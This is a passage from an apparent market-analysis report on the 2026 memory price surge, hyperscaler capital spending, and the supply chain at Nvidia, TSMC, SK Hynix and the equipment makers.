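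A customer could also ask for a lower price now in return for a longer contract. A maker with half-empty factories might well accept, especially if the alternative was to sue Amazon or Microsoft. The deposit and minimum payments would not prevent such a request, but they would give the maker bargaining power that it largely lacked in 2019 and 2023.

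## Memory prices and their effect on the spending plans

Memory makers began accepting price ceilings in some long-term contracts in the second quarter of 2026. By then, the price of ordinary DRAM had nearly doubled in three months. Part of the increase in the hyperscalers' planned spending therefore reflected higher memory prices rather than extra machines.

### How a shortage becomes a price

The contract price of memory is what a maker and a large buyer agree on for a period, usually a quarter. The spot price is what traders and smaller buyers pay for single lots. Hyperscalers, server makers and phone companies buy mostly at contract prices, so contract prices matter more for capex. TrendForce surveys the market and publishes the average change in contract prices, first as a forecast and sometimes later as an actual figure.

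A memory maker's first quote can rise during negotiations if buyers ask for more than it can supply. In October 2025, for example, cloud companies increased their orders and makers raised their quotes for server DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was 53–58%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. The steepest quarterly increases in earlier booms had been about 35%.

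Memory suppliers and buyers often agree on contract prices well after the quarter has begun, so a flat month is weak evidence that a rally has ended. Most first-quarter prices for 2026 were final by the end of February, so an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs stayed at about $13 in March after 11 months of increases, as SemiMedia's *DRAM pauses after rally as NAND extends gains, Q2 rebound expected* (2026) reports. In the second quarter, talks over phone memory were not due to finish until late May. Samsung wanted one large increase, while SK Hynix preferred to raise its prices in stages, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026).

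Memory makers also decide how much each customer gets. A buyer that refuses a higher price risks losing its allocation to one that accepts, and in 2026 the cloud companies usually accepted. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) explains that other customers then accepted higher prices too, to protect their own supply.

Memory makers can shift capacity between server, PC and phone DRAM, so they have little reason to sell phone memory cheaply when server customers would pay more. A shortage of server memory therefore spreads to products that have little to do with AI. In February, TrendForce expected first-quarter prices to rise about 90% for both server and phone DRAM and more than 100% for PC DRAM.

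### Prices in each quarter of 2026

The table gives TrendForce's latest available figure for each quarter's change in contract prices. Only the first DRAM figure is a settled result.

| Quarter of 2026 | Ordinary DRAM | NAND flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | +93–98% | +55–60% |
| Second | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| Third | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| Fourth | +10–15% | +8–13% |

The first-quarter NAND figure comes from TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). The second- and third-quarter forecasts come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

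Compounding the four quarters' price changes puts ordinary DRAM at about 3.8 to 4.4 times its price at the end of 2025, and NAND at about 3.1 to 3.6 times. These figures are rough, but revenue growth supports them. DRAM revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter while bit shipments grew only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). TrendForce (2026) reported that revenue at the five largest listed NAND makers rose 77% in the same quarter.

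TrendForce's early DRAM forecasts were much too low. It first expected prices to rise by 55–60% in the first quarter, then raised that to 90–95%, and the final increase was slightly higher still. For NAND, it expected a fourth-quarter rise of 15–20%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), but cut this to 8–13% in November, as 권 (2026) reports in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

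DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly, according to the newest figures. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports third-quarter DRAM revenue of $192.6 billion and an unchanged forecast that ordinary DRAM prices will rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter. TrendForce attributes the slowdown to long-term contracts that cap prices on nearly half of the volume customers buy, and to PC and phone makers being close to the most they can pay.

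Counterpoint, another market-research firm, found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Shipments grew by only about 4%, and the average price reached $1.90 per gigabit. If the shipment growth is also year on year, the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

Ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply at the start of 2026, while contract prices for HBM, which AI accelerators depend on, fell. Those contract prices had mostly been settled the year before. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year to the third quarter, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of DDR memory rose by 500%.

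The contract price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could rise by 70–140% in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). That would make accelerators more expensive to build just as price rises for ordinary server memory are easing.

TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that TrendForce's central forecast is for the first broad price fall in early 2028. The fall could come a quarter earlier if server purchases slow more sharply and buyers start using up their stocks.

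NAND prices are much closer to falling than DRAM prices. In *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, Han (2026) reported that suppliers were already saying prices could no longer rise. In *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, 권 (2026) reported that TrendForce now expects NAND prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices of all NAND products to decline from the second. Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for solid-state drives by more than North American companies added. They also ordered less DRAM, but North American companies bought the supply this freed up.

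Spot prices for both were slipping by late November. The price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip fell by 0.7% to about $60, or $3.77 per gigabit. That is roughly twice Counterpoint's average price for all DRAM sold in the third quarter. The two figures cover different products, but the gap suggests that contract prices could keep rising for a while even as spot prices fall.

### Larger budgets for the same machines

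Take a hyperscaler that plans to spend $100 on servers, including $30 for memory. If memory prices double, the same servers cost $130. The company can raise its budget by $30, buy 23% fewer servers or order them with less memory.

Microsoft raised its planned spending to $190 billion, and higher prices for memory and other components accounted for $25 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion*. The same purchases would otherwise have cost $165 billion, so higher prices added about 15% to the cost. They could also explain as much as two thirds of the $38 billion by which Microsoft's figure exceeded analysts' average estimate, although the analysts had probably already allowed for some inflation.

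Meta's $10 billion increase to its spending plan in April may have bought very little extra equipment. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg attributed most of the increase to component costs, "particularly memory pricing", index.vn reports. If so, less than $5 billion was left for everything else, including more machines.

Amazon kept its plan at $200 billion that month, although Andy Jassy said memory costs had "skyrocketed" and that the company was working to control them. Either Amazon had already allowed for the higher prices in February, or its $200 billion would buy less than planned.

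A bigger budget helps a single hyperscaler get its servers, but memory makers can't quickly produce much more memory. If every hyperscaler spends more to keep its planned number of servers, they bid against one another and the next contract price rises again. As a group, they can get more memory only if other customers get less.

TrendForce argues that higher memory prices also help Nvidia justify raising its accelerator prices, so hyperscalers need even more money to buy the same number of chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expected the price of Nvidia's B200 accelerator to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026, largely because of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year*. But SemiAnalysis also found that Nvidia pays far less for DRAM than hyperscalers do, so Nvidia's own costs may have risen by less than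 they would have at open-market memory prices.

Hyperscalers have also started to save memory. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that some servers have moved from 96- or 128-gigabyte modules to 32- or 64-gigabyte ones. Replacing each 128-gigabyte module with a 64-gigabyte one halves a server's memory, so its memory bill stays the same if the price per gigabyte doubles.

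Some of the memory bought with 2026 budgets will go into later servers. A shortage of CPUs slowed server assembly in the second quarter, and American cloud companies stockpiled DRAM while they waited. They kept buying because they expected memory supply to be tighter in 2027. TrendForce initially estimated that the supply of server memory modules would grow by only 15–20% that year, much more slowly than shipments of server CPUs.

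### How much of the budget goes on memory

SemiAnalysis estimated in April that memory would account for about 30% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. In August, TrendForce estimated 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027. Both are estimates of memory's share of total capex, so the two figures for 2026 ought to be similar.

Timing explains some of the gap. In April SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to more than double during the year, whereas by August TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise by about 270%. The two firms may also count different companies, since TrendForce expected capex to grow by 98% in 2026, clearly more than the growth at the four hyperscalers.

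Even so, TrendForce's figures for memory's share of spending look too high. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical-infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment. If memory made up 47% of the whole budget, it would account for about 72% of spending on that equipment, leaving about 28% for processors, networking and every other part. A 68% share would be more than Alphabet spends on all of that equipment.

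The forecast for 2027 also implies that spending on everything except memory would fall. TrendForce expected total capex to grow by 50% that year. For every $100 spent in 2026, memory would rise from $47 to $102, and everything else would fall from $53 to $48. Hyperscalers that plan to build more data centres are unlikely to spend 9% less on buildings, power and processors. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for 2027 memory revenue, which makes a 68% share of capex for memory even harder to defend.

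The SemiAnalysis figure fits Alphabet's accounts better, since 30% of the budget would be a little under half of equipment spending. The true share for 2026 is probably above 30% but much closer to 30% than to 47%, because the figure predates most of the second-quarter price rise.

### Separating price from volume

The Canadian bank RBC looked only at growth and attributed about 45% of the increase in cloud companies' 2026 capex to memory. The four hyperscalers' capex was $410 billion in 2025, and the midpoint of their October guidance for 2026 is $730 billion, an increase of $320 billion. RBC's estimate would put memory's part of that increase at about $144 billion. Without that amount, their capex would have grown by about 43% instead of 78%.

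The companies certainly bought more memory than in 2025, so some of that $144 billion paid for extra volume rather than higher prices.

A second calculation isolates the effect of price, using memory's share of the budget and the increase in the average price that the hyperscalers paid. If memory takes 30% of a $730 billion budget, they spend $219 billion on it. If they paid twice the 2025 price on average, the same memory would have cost about $110 billion in 2025, and higher prices account for the other $110 billion.

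The table repeats this for both estimates of memory's share. The higher price multiple, 3.7, is the rise in Samsung's average memory price between 2025 and the first nine months of 2026.

| Memory's share of capex | Average price against 2025 | Cost of higher prices | Share of capex growth | Capex growth without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2 times | $110bn | 34% | 51% |
| 30% | 3.7 times | $160bn | 50% | 39% |
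| 47% | 2 times | $172bn | 54% | 36% |
| 47% | 3.7 times | $250bn | 78% | 17% |

The hyperscalers' true multiple was probably below 3.7, because they buy a lot of HBM, directly or inside accelerators, and its price fell while other memory became more expensive. Nvidia's discount on DRAM also lowers what they pay for its machines, if Nvidia passes the saving on.

Microsoft's figure gives a lower estimate. If higher component prices made up the same 13% of all four companies' spending, they would account for $96 billion, or 30% of the growth. But Microsoft may have measured the increase against its planned prices, which could already have included some inflation. Its figure also covers components other than memory.

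Higher memory prices therefore probably account for between a third and a half of the growth in capex. Narrowing this range would require the prices that hyperscalers paid, which they keep secret. Even so, in every row of the table except the least plausible, spending at 2025 memory prices grew by more than a third in one year.

Memory will cost hyperscalers more in 2027 than in 2026 even if prices stop rising, because it was much cheaper in January 2026 than in December. Ordinary DRAM cost about 27% more in the fourth quarter than on average over the year, based on the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly figures. A hyperscaler that buys the same amount in 2027 at fourth-quarter prices will pay that much more than in 2026. If prices follow TrendForce's forecast for 2027, the increase will be about 45%. Buyers with price ceilings will pay less than these estimates.

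### Where the money went

DRAM revenue almost doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, according to TrendForce's figures:

| DRAM revenue | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | $37.3bn | $61.0bn | $72.8bn |
| SK Hynix | $28.0bn | $38.6bn | $55.3bn |
| Micron | $21.8bn | $36.0bn | $39.8bn |
| All others | $9.9bn | $19.2bn | $24.7bn |
| Total | $97.0bn | $154.7bn | $192.6bn |

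SK Hynix grew more slowly than its two main rivals in the first half because HBM made up more of its shipments than of theirs. It caught up in the third quarter, when it sharply raised prices for cloud customers and its revenue grew by 43%. Third-quarter revenue also rose at the smaller companies, by about 60% at Nanya and about 49% at Winbond, two Taiwanese firms that make older types of DRAM that the big three are abandoning.

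Most of the additional money became profit, because raising a chip's price does not raise the cost of making it. SK Hynix's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, including research and depreciation, was 80% in the third quarter of 2026. The operating margin of Samsung's chip division was about 72%. Its margin on memory alone may well have been higher, because the division also includes the foundry business.

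In September, Micron reported a gross margin of 87%. This is not directly comparable with the other two figures. Gross margin does not subtract research and administration costs, so Micron's operating margin was lower.

At an 80% operating margin, SK Hynix spends $20 for every $100 of sales. If its prices halved and its costs and shipments stayed the same, it would still make $30 on $50 of sales, a 60% margin. If prices fell by three quarters, roughly to their level at the end of 2025, it would make $5 on $25 of sales. Memory makers could therefore cut prices sharply before losing money, although depreciation on their new factories will gradually raise their costs.

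The chip industry now depends much more on memory. In August Gartner (2026), a market-research firm, forecast that memory revenue would rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, and from 27% to 54% of all semiconductor revenue. That forecast now looks low, because TrendForce's November forecasts and growth rates for 2027 imply about $1 trillion for 2026.

### PC and phone makers

PC and phone companies can't pass on higher costs as easily as a hyperscaler can raise its budget. TrendForce estimated in late 2025 that memory usually makes up 10–15% of the cost of a phone's parts. In a phone with $200 of parts, memory might cost $25. If memory prices triple, the parts cost $250, and the maker has to charge more, earn less or put less memory in the phone.

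A tripling of memory prices is a realistic assumption. TrendForce expected contract prices for LPDDR4X, a type of DRAM common in cheaper phones, to rise by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and by at least 70–75% in the second. Together those increases would more than triple the price in six months. In late 2025 TrendForce had expected phone makers' total parts costs to rise by 5–7% in 2026, or perhaps more.

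Higher memory prices affect cheap devices most because their margins are thin. By the end of March, the memory in some consumer electronics cost more than the finished product sold for. In the third quarter, phone companies were preparing to raise retail prices and becoming more cautious about production, while prices were expected to rise for all notebooks. PC brands also put smaller solid-state drives in their mainstream models, so comparing retail prices alone understates the increase.

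Large companies were affected too. American phone brands began to settle their first-quarter memory contracts in late 2025, ahead of their Chinese competitors, but Apple still raised its prices in 2026. Samsung both buys and sells memory, and its device business made a loss while its chip division earned record profits.

Weak sales of PCs and phones would normally bring memory prices down. In 2026 they had little effect on DRAM prices because makers moved capacity to servers as consumer demand fell. TrendForce lowered its outlook for PC demand in the second quarter, but makers cut deliveries to PC companies at the same time. Companies that had received too little then had to pay more for the rest of the memory they needed.

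For NAND, weaker consumer demand did more to slow price increases. By July PC makers held large stocks of solid-state drives and were resisting further increases, and phone storage had become easier to get. In the autumn phone makers were using up their existing storage chips and buying only enough new ones to stay on good terms with suppliers. PC makers were still buying memory aggressively because they feared that servers would take even more of the supply in 2027.

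## Nvidia, TSMC and the makers of chip equipment

Nvidia doesn't run chip factories, so when its customers raise their budgets, it reserves more of its suppliers' output, often years ahead, and risks not needing all of it.

### Nvidia's sales and orders

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, divides the data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses.

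Nvidia's hyperscale figure is about 29% of the $210 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent in the third quarter. This is close to the earlier example, which assumed that $30 of every $100 went to the accelerator designer. The comparison is approximate because Nvidia's quarter ended almost four weeks later and its hyperscale category may include other companies.

Nvidia's sales to smaller clouds and other businesses rose by 195%, which implies that its sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71%. The four hyperscalers' capex grew by 84% over roughly the same period. Nvidia may therefore have received a slightly smaller share of their budgets than a year earlier, as memory prices rose and the hyperscalers bought more accelerators they had designed themselves.

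Nvidia's promises to its suppliers grew much faster than its sales:

| Nvidia | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre revenue for the quarter | $51.2bn | about $89bn | $107.6bn |
| Inventory | $19.8bn | $31.6bn | $39.7bn |
| Supply commitments | $50.3bn | $279bn | $390bn |

The inventory and commitments for October 2025 come from Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*. The newest inventory figure comes from Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of Nvidia's filings.

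Nvidia's inventory doubled in a year, but so did the cost of the goods it sold. At each of the three dates in the table, it held enough inventory for about 17 weeks of sales. Its commitments grew much faster than its costs. In October 2025 they covered about ten months of costs at that quarter's rate. A year later they covered more than three years of costs at the much higher rate of autumn 2026.

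Long-term memory contracts were the main reason for the latest rise, according to Insider. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). That is about as long as the five-year contracts memory makers have been signing, so some of Nvidia's $390 billion is probably money that SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron count as future sales.

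Raw materials and half-finished products made up 78% of Nvidia's inventory in July 2026, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*. Their value rose from about $6 billion to $25 billion, while that of finished products fell from about $9 billion to $7 billion. Nvidia was stockpiling parts, especially memory, ahead of the launch of its Vera Rubin platform, rather than accumulating unsold accelerators.

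### Higher costs and slower growth

Nvidia bought memory early but was still exposed to rising prices. It kept about 75% of its revenue after production costs in the October quarter and expects to keep only 71–72% in the next one. Hsiao reported in August that Nvidia was paying more for memory several quarters before it could charge customers more. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia has since revised its pricing for fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027.

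Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the January quarter, 12% more than in the October quarter, but an extra week makes that growth look stronger than it is. Spread evenly over 14 weeks, the forecast is equivalent to about $121 billion for a normal 13-week quarter. That would be only 4% more than in October, after growth of 20% the quarter before. Underlying growth could be higher because companies don't ship evenly from week to week, and Nvidia has often beaten its forecasts.

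In August, Nvidia took the unusual step of forecasting a full year ahead. It expected revenue to grow by 70% in fiscal 2028, while analysts had expected 44% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). In the same announcement, it put growth in demand for its AI chips at 100%. If both figures are right, Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales for at least another year. In November, it raised the forecast to about 75%, which suggests it had found somewhat more supply.

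Nvidia is also taking on more of its customers' risk. Customers owed it $81 billion at the end of October, partly because it gave reliable customers longer to pay. That is about 64 days of sales, up from 53 a year earlier. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for the construction of the PORTS-Pike data-centre campus. If AI spending fell sharply, Nvidia might have to pay for memory it no longer needed while some of its customers struggled to pay their debts.

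### The change of chief executive

On 12 November 2026, five days before these results, Nvidia announced that its co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Kress became interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent one, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair.

Jones told investors that the reason was the disclosure of "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", Kerravala reports. Huang said publicly that he was willing to return. Hours later, Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate him and declined to answer questions about its continuing investigation.

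Huang's resignation has had no visible effect on supply so far. The quarter closed before he left, so its good results don't show whether his departure had any effect. The higher forecast for fiscal 2028 is better evidence, because Kress gave it after he left. She also said that customers and suppliers fully supported the company, but any interim chief executive would be expected to say that.

Huang's successor as chief executive of Nvidia will have less freedom than a new chief executive usually does. Nvidia has announced its main products only as far as Feynman, due in 2028, but its supply agreements run about two years beyond that. The successor will inherit large orders for parts that will go into products Nvidia has not yet announced.

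### Broadcom and the custom accelerators

Broadcom helps Google and others develop custom accelerators, and orders the wafers and packaging for these chips from TSMC. Its AI revenue was about $20 billion in the fiscal year that ended in early November 2025. That December it had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over the following 18 months, or about $49 billion a year.

In March 2026 Broadcom told investors that it expected more than $100 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2027 and that it, too, had already secured the supplies to make them. That would be double the yearly rate implied by the December order book.

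Custom accelerators compete with Nvidia's for the same HBM and TSMC factories. If Nvidia has reserved most of the output for the next few years, even a good new custom design has to wait for the remaining supply.

### TSMC's budget

In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion on new capacity that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. By October it had raised the range to $60–64 billion. On 15 October it raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% but left the spending range unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

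Sales growth explains most of the increase in TSMC's budget. Its revenue was about $122 billion in 2025, and in January the company expected it to grow by close to 30%. The table compares TSMC's spending plans with the revenue it expected at the time, using the middle of each range.

| | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, actual | $41bn | $122bn | 33% |
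| 2026, January forecast | $54bn | $159bn | 34% |
| 2026, October forecast | $62bn | $176bn | 35% |

TSMC's capital spending as a share of sales hardly changed, whereas the share fell by roughly half or more at the three memory makers. TSMC's sales grew mainly because it made more chips and more advanced ones. Its revenue was not inflated by a quadrupling of prices, as the memory makers' was, so its ratio is a better sign of how fast the company is expanding. Its capital budget for 2026 is about 50% larger than its spending in 2025.

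TSMC's capital spending was $13.8 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). If it spent no more than that in either of the first two quarters, it needs to spend at least $18.6 billion in the fourth to reach the bottom of its full-year guidance. The unchanged guidance may therefore partly reflect how quickly TSMC can build factories and take delivery of machines.

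TSMC attributed its growth to strong demand for its most advanced processes. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter, and phones made up 21%. The 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia uses for Vera Rubin, brought in a third of wafer revenue, and the newer 2-nanometre process brought in another 8%.

### Asking the customers' customers

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that investing on this scale made him nervous. A foundry can't easily tell from its own orders how much demand is real, because TSMC sells to Nvidia and Broadcom, not to the companies that will run the finished accelerators. A hyperscaler short of chips may ask both suppliers for more than it needs.

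Wei therefore spent several months questioning the cloud companies as well as TSMC's direct customers. He told investors that the cloud companies had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and that he had also checked whether they could afford their plans.

This was a sensible check on double ordering, because each cloud company knows how many accelerators it wants in total. It was a weaker check on whether the boom will last, because the cloud companies had an incentive to sound confident. If TSMC builds too much, they would get more chips at better prices, while TSMC would be left with idle factories.

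The hyperscalers' finances have also become less reassuring since January. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, partly because of its spending on equipment. The hyperscalers can still borrow easily, but a judgement from January that they could fund all their spending from their own profits would need to be reconsidered.

TSMC nevertheless kept expanding. In October Wei said the company had nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide, as 张雅琦 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. Over the next few years it plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. It added a 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which should enter volume production in the first half of 2028. It also brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027.

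TSMC is also looking at sites in Texas, and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on the condition that TSMC runs it. Its interest in using someone else's factory suggests that empty factories are not its main worry.

TSMC says it is too early to give a budget for 2027. The average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion, about 20% more than in 2026, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

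### Why packaging can hold up finished processors

A finished processor can't work as an accelerator until advanced packaging joins it to its HBM. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processors and memory stacks on a thin layer of wiring called the interposer, then mounts the assembly on a larger base called the substrate.

The interposers, like the chips, are made on round wafers 300 millimetres across, but each one is far larger than a chip. Engineers measure them in multiples of the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is 858 square millimetres. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the limit and is developing versions nine and 14 times the limit, according to 张雅琦.

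The table shows how many square packages of each size would fit on one wafer. The counts don't account for gaps between packages or for faulty packages.

| Package size | Area | Whole packages per wafer | Share of the wafer used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times the limit | 4,290 mm² | 12 | 73% |
| 9 times the limit | 7,722 mm² | 5 | 55% |
| 14 times the limit | 12,012 mm² | 3 | 51% |

Suppose an accelerator contains two processor chips, each as large as the reticle limit allows, in the smallest package in the table. One processor wafer holds about 60 such chips, enough for 30 accelerators if every chip works. A packaging wafer holds only 12 accelerators, so TSMC would need 2.5 packaging wafers for each processor wafer. If 30% of the processors were faulty, it would still need 1.75.

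TSMC could therefore double its output of processors without shipping any more accelerators if its packaging lines were already full. Bigger packages make this bottleneck worse. A package nine times the limit might hold twice as many processors, but only five would fit on a wafer, so each processor wafer would need three packaging wafers.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Industry estimates from early 2026 put CoWoS capacity at about 75,000–80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to roughly 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026. If these are right, packaging capacity was growing by about 60% in a year, faster than TSMC's revenue. But packages are also getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer, and the number of finished accelerators grows more slowly than the number of wafers.

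Large packages also waste much of a round wafer because square shapes fit badly near its edge. TSMC is developing a method called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels instead, partly to control costs.

Nvidia doesn't rely on TSMC alone for packaging. In November it announced that it was working with Amkor of the United States and SPIL of Taiwan to expand packaging capacity. It also signed agreements for more substrates with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and with Kinsus of Taiwan. A shortage of substrates can stop production just as a shortage of HBM can, though a substrate costs far less than the chips on it.

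Kinsus, a substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the full extra capacity planned for the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia evidently expects to need far more packages by then, since substrates made to its design have few other uses.

### The companies that make the machines

TSMC and the memory makers buy most of their machines from a few suppliers, each strong in different steps of production:

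- ASML prints the circuit patterns. It is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest ones.
- Applied Materials specialises in laying down thin layers of material, and also makes machines for many other steps.
- Lam Research is strongest in etching, which includes cutting the deep, narrow holes that DRAM and NAND need.
- Tokyo Electron leads in the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material before printing and develop the pattern afterwards.

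Making HBM also requires bonding machines, which use heat and pressure to join thin memory chips. Hanmi Semiconductor and Hanwha Semitech of South Korea are among the main makers of these machines.

ASML's orders jumped before the hyperscalers published their January plans. It received €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025, up from €5.4 billion in the previous quarter. It ended the year with a backlog of €38.8 billion, close to the top of the €34–39 billion range it forecast for 2026 sales. The company announced these figures on 28 January 2026, the same day that Meta and Microsoft reported. Chip makers had clearly begun preparing in 2025 for higher demand, as the memory makers' statements also suggest.

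ASML's orders can no longer serve as the same early sign, because the company stopped publishing them quarterly after that report. Long contracts would make quarterly orders harder to interpret anyway. Under a multi-year agreement, such as Micron's with ASML, a chip maker can settle its purchases well before it needs the machines, so the machine maker can order lenses and other slow-to-make parts with more confidence.

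A shortage of clean-room space limited sales of chip-making equipment at the start of 2026. In January Lam Research expected the industry to spend about $135 billion on wafer-fabrication equipment that year, and said the shortage was holding the figure down. Applied Materials forecast in February that its chip-equipment sales would grow by more than 20%. Both companies expected a stronger second half, when more clean rooms would be ready.

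SEMI, the equipment makers' industry body, forecast in December 2025 that worldwide equipment sales would be $145 billion in 2026 and $156 billion in 2027. Its total is broader than Lam's because it includes machines for testing and packaging.

Later budgets make both of SEMI's figures look too low. SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC together planned to spend about $180 billion in 2026. If two thirds of that went on machines, as in the earlier example, they would buy about $120 billion worth. That would leave $25 billion of SEMI's forecast for every other chip maker in the world, though buyers in China alone spent about twice that in 2024. Two thirds may be too high for a year in which the companies were putting up so many buildings, but the share would have to fall to about half for the forecast to look plausible.

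The gap is likely to widen in 2027. Micron plans to nearly double its spending, SK Hynix has promised another considerable increase, and analysts expect TSMC to spend at least $13 billion more. Given those plans, SEMI's forecast of only 8% growth in equipment sales looks too low, unless the equipment makers run out of capacity.

### SK Hynix's talks on HBM4 machines

In mid-November 2026, SK Hynix was discussing orders for machines to bond, cut and test HBM4 so that it could add assembly capacity, according to equipment suppliers quoted in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026). It wanted to install the machines in the first half of 2027 and asked for some by the end of March.

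The machines would probably go to P&T6 in Cheongju, an old chip factory that SK Hynix has been turning into an HBM assembly plant since early 2026. One industry source estimated that the plant could process more than 20,000 additional wafers a month if SK Hynix used all the empty space. These details come from suppliers' accounts of talks rather than a company announcement, so the final order could be smaller.

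P&T6 can only assemble DRAM made at other factories. The timing makes sense because SK Hynix expects M15X, which makes DRAM mainly for HBM4, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Without more assembly machines, some of that DRAM might have to wait to be assembled. But if M15X and the other factories can't supply another 20,000 wafers a month, SK Hynix would have to take them from ordinary DRAM, which would worsen the shortage there.

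The move to eight-layer stacks could make testing machines scarce before bonding machines are. For a given number of DRAM chips, SK Hynix does as much bonding as before but has more finished stacks to test.

The talks continued after Huang's resignation, which some in Korea feared would unsettle the AI industry. 권 reports that suppliers generally expect demand for HBM to hold up even if Nvidia stumbles, since AMD and Broadcom would buy more. That is plausible if the problem affects only Nvidia, but AMD and Broadcom would not make up for a cut in the hyperscalers' budgets, because all three companies sell to them.

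### Which part of the chain set the pace

The table compares how quickly companies at different stages can add capacity, using plans from the second half of 2026.

| Stage | Example | Status in 2026 | Next date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM assembly, existing building | SK Hynix, P&T6 | discussing orders in November | machines installed in the first half of 2027 |
| Foundry, finished building | TSMC, second Arizona factory | installing machines in October | production in the third quarter of 2027 |
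| Substrates | Kinsus | new agreement in November | first output in the second half of 2027; full extra capacity in the third quarter of 2028 |
| Foundry, new building | TSMC, extra Tainan factory | announced by October | production in the first half of 2028 |
| Memory, new building | SK Hynix, Y2 | approved in August | first clean room in June 2029 |

Nvidia and Broadcom can act fastest because they only have to sign contracts. Nvidia added $111 billion to its supply commitments in three months. In the short run, such contracts mostly determine which customer gets the existing output. They add to supply later only if they lead the supplier to build more capacity.

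New memory factories take the longest of the items in the table, but SK Hynix's Y2 makes the difference look larger than it is, because the company doesn't plan to start building it until July 2027, while TSMC may already have prepared the land in Tainan. Y2's first clean room should open just under two years after construction starts.

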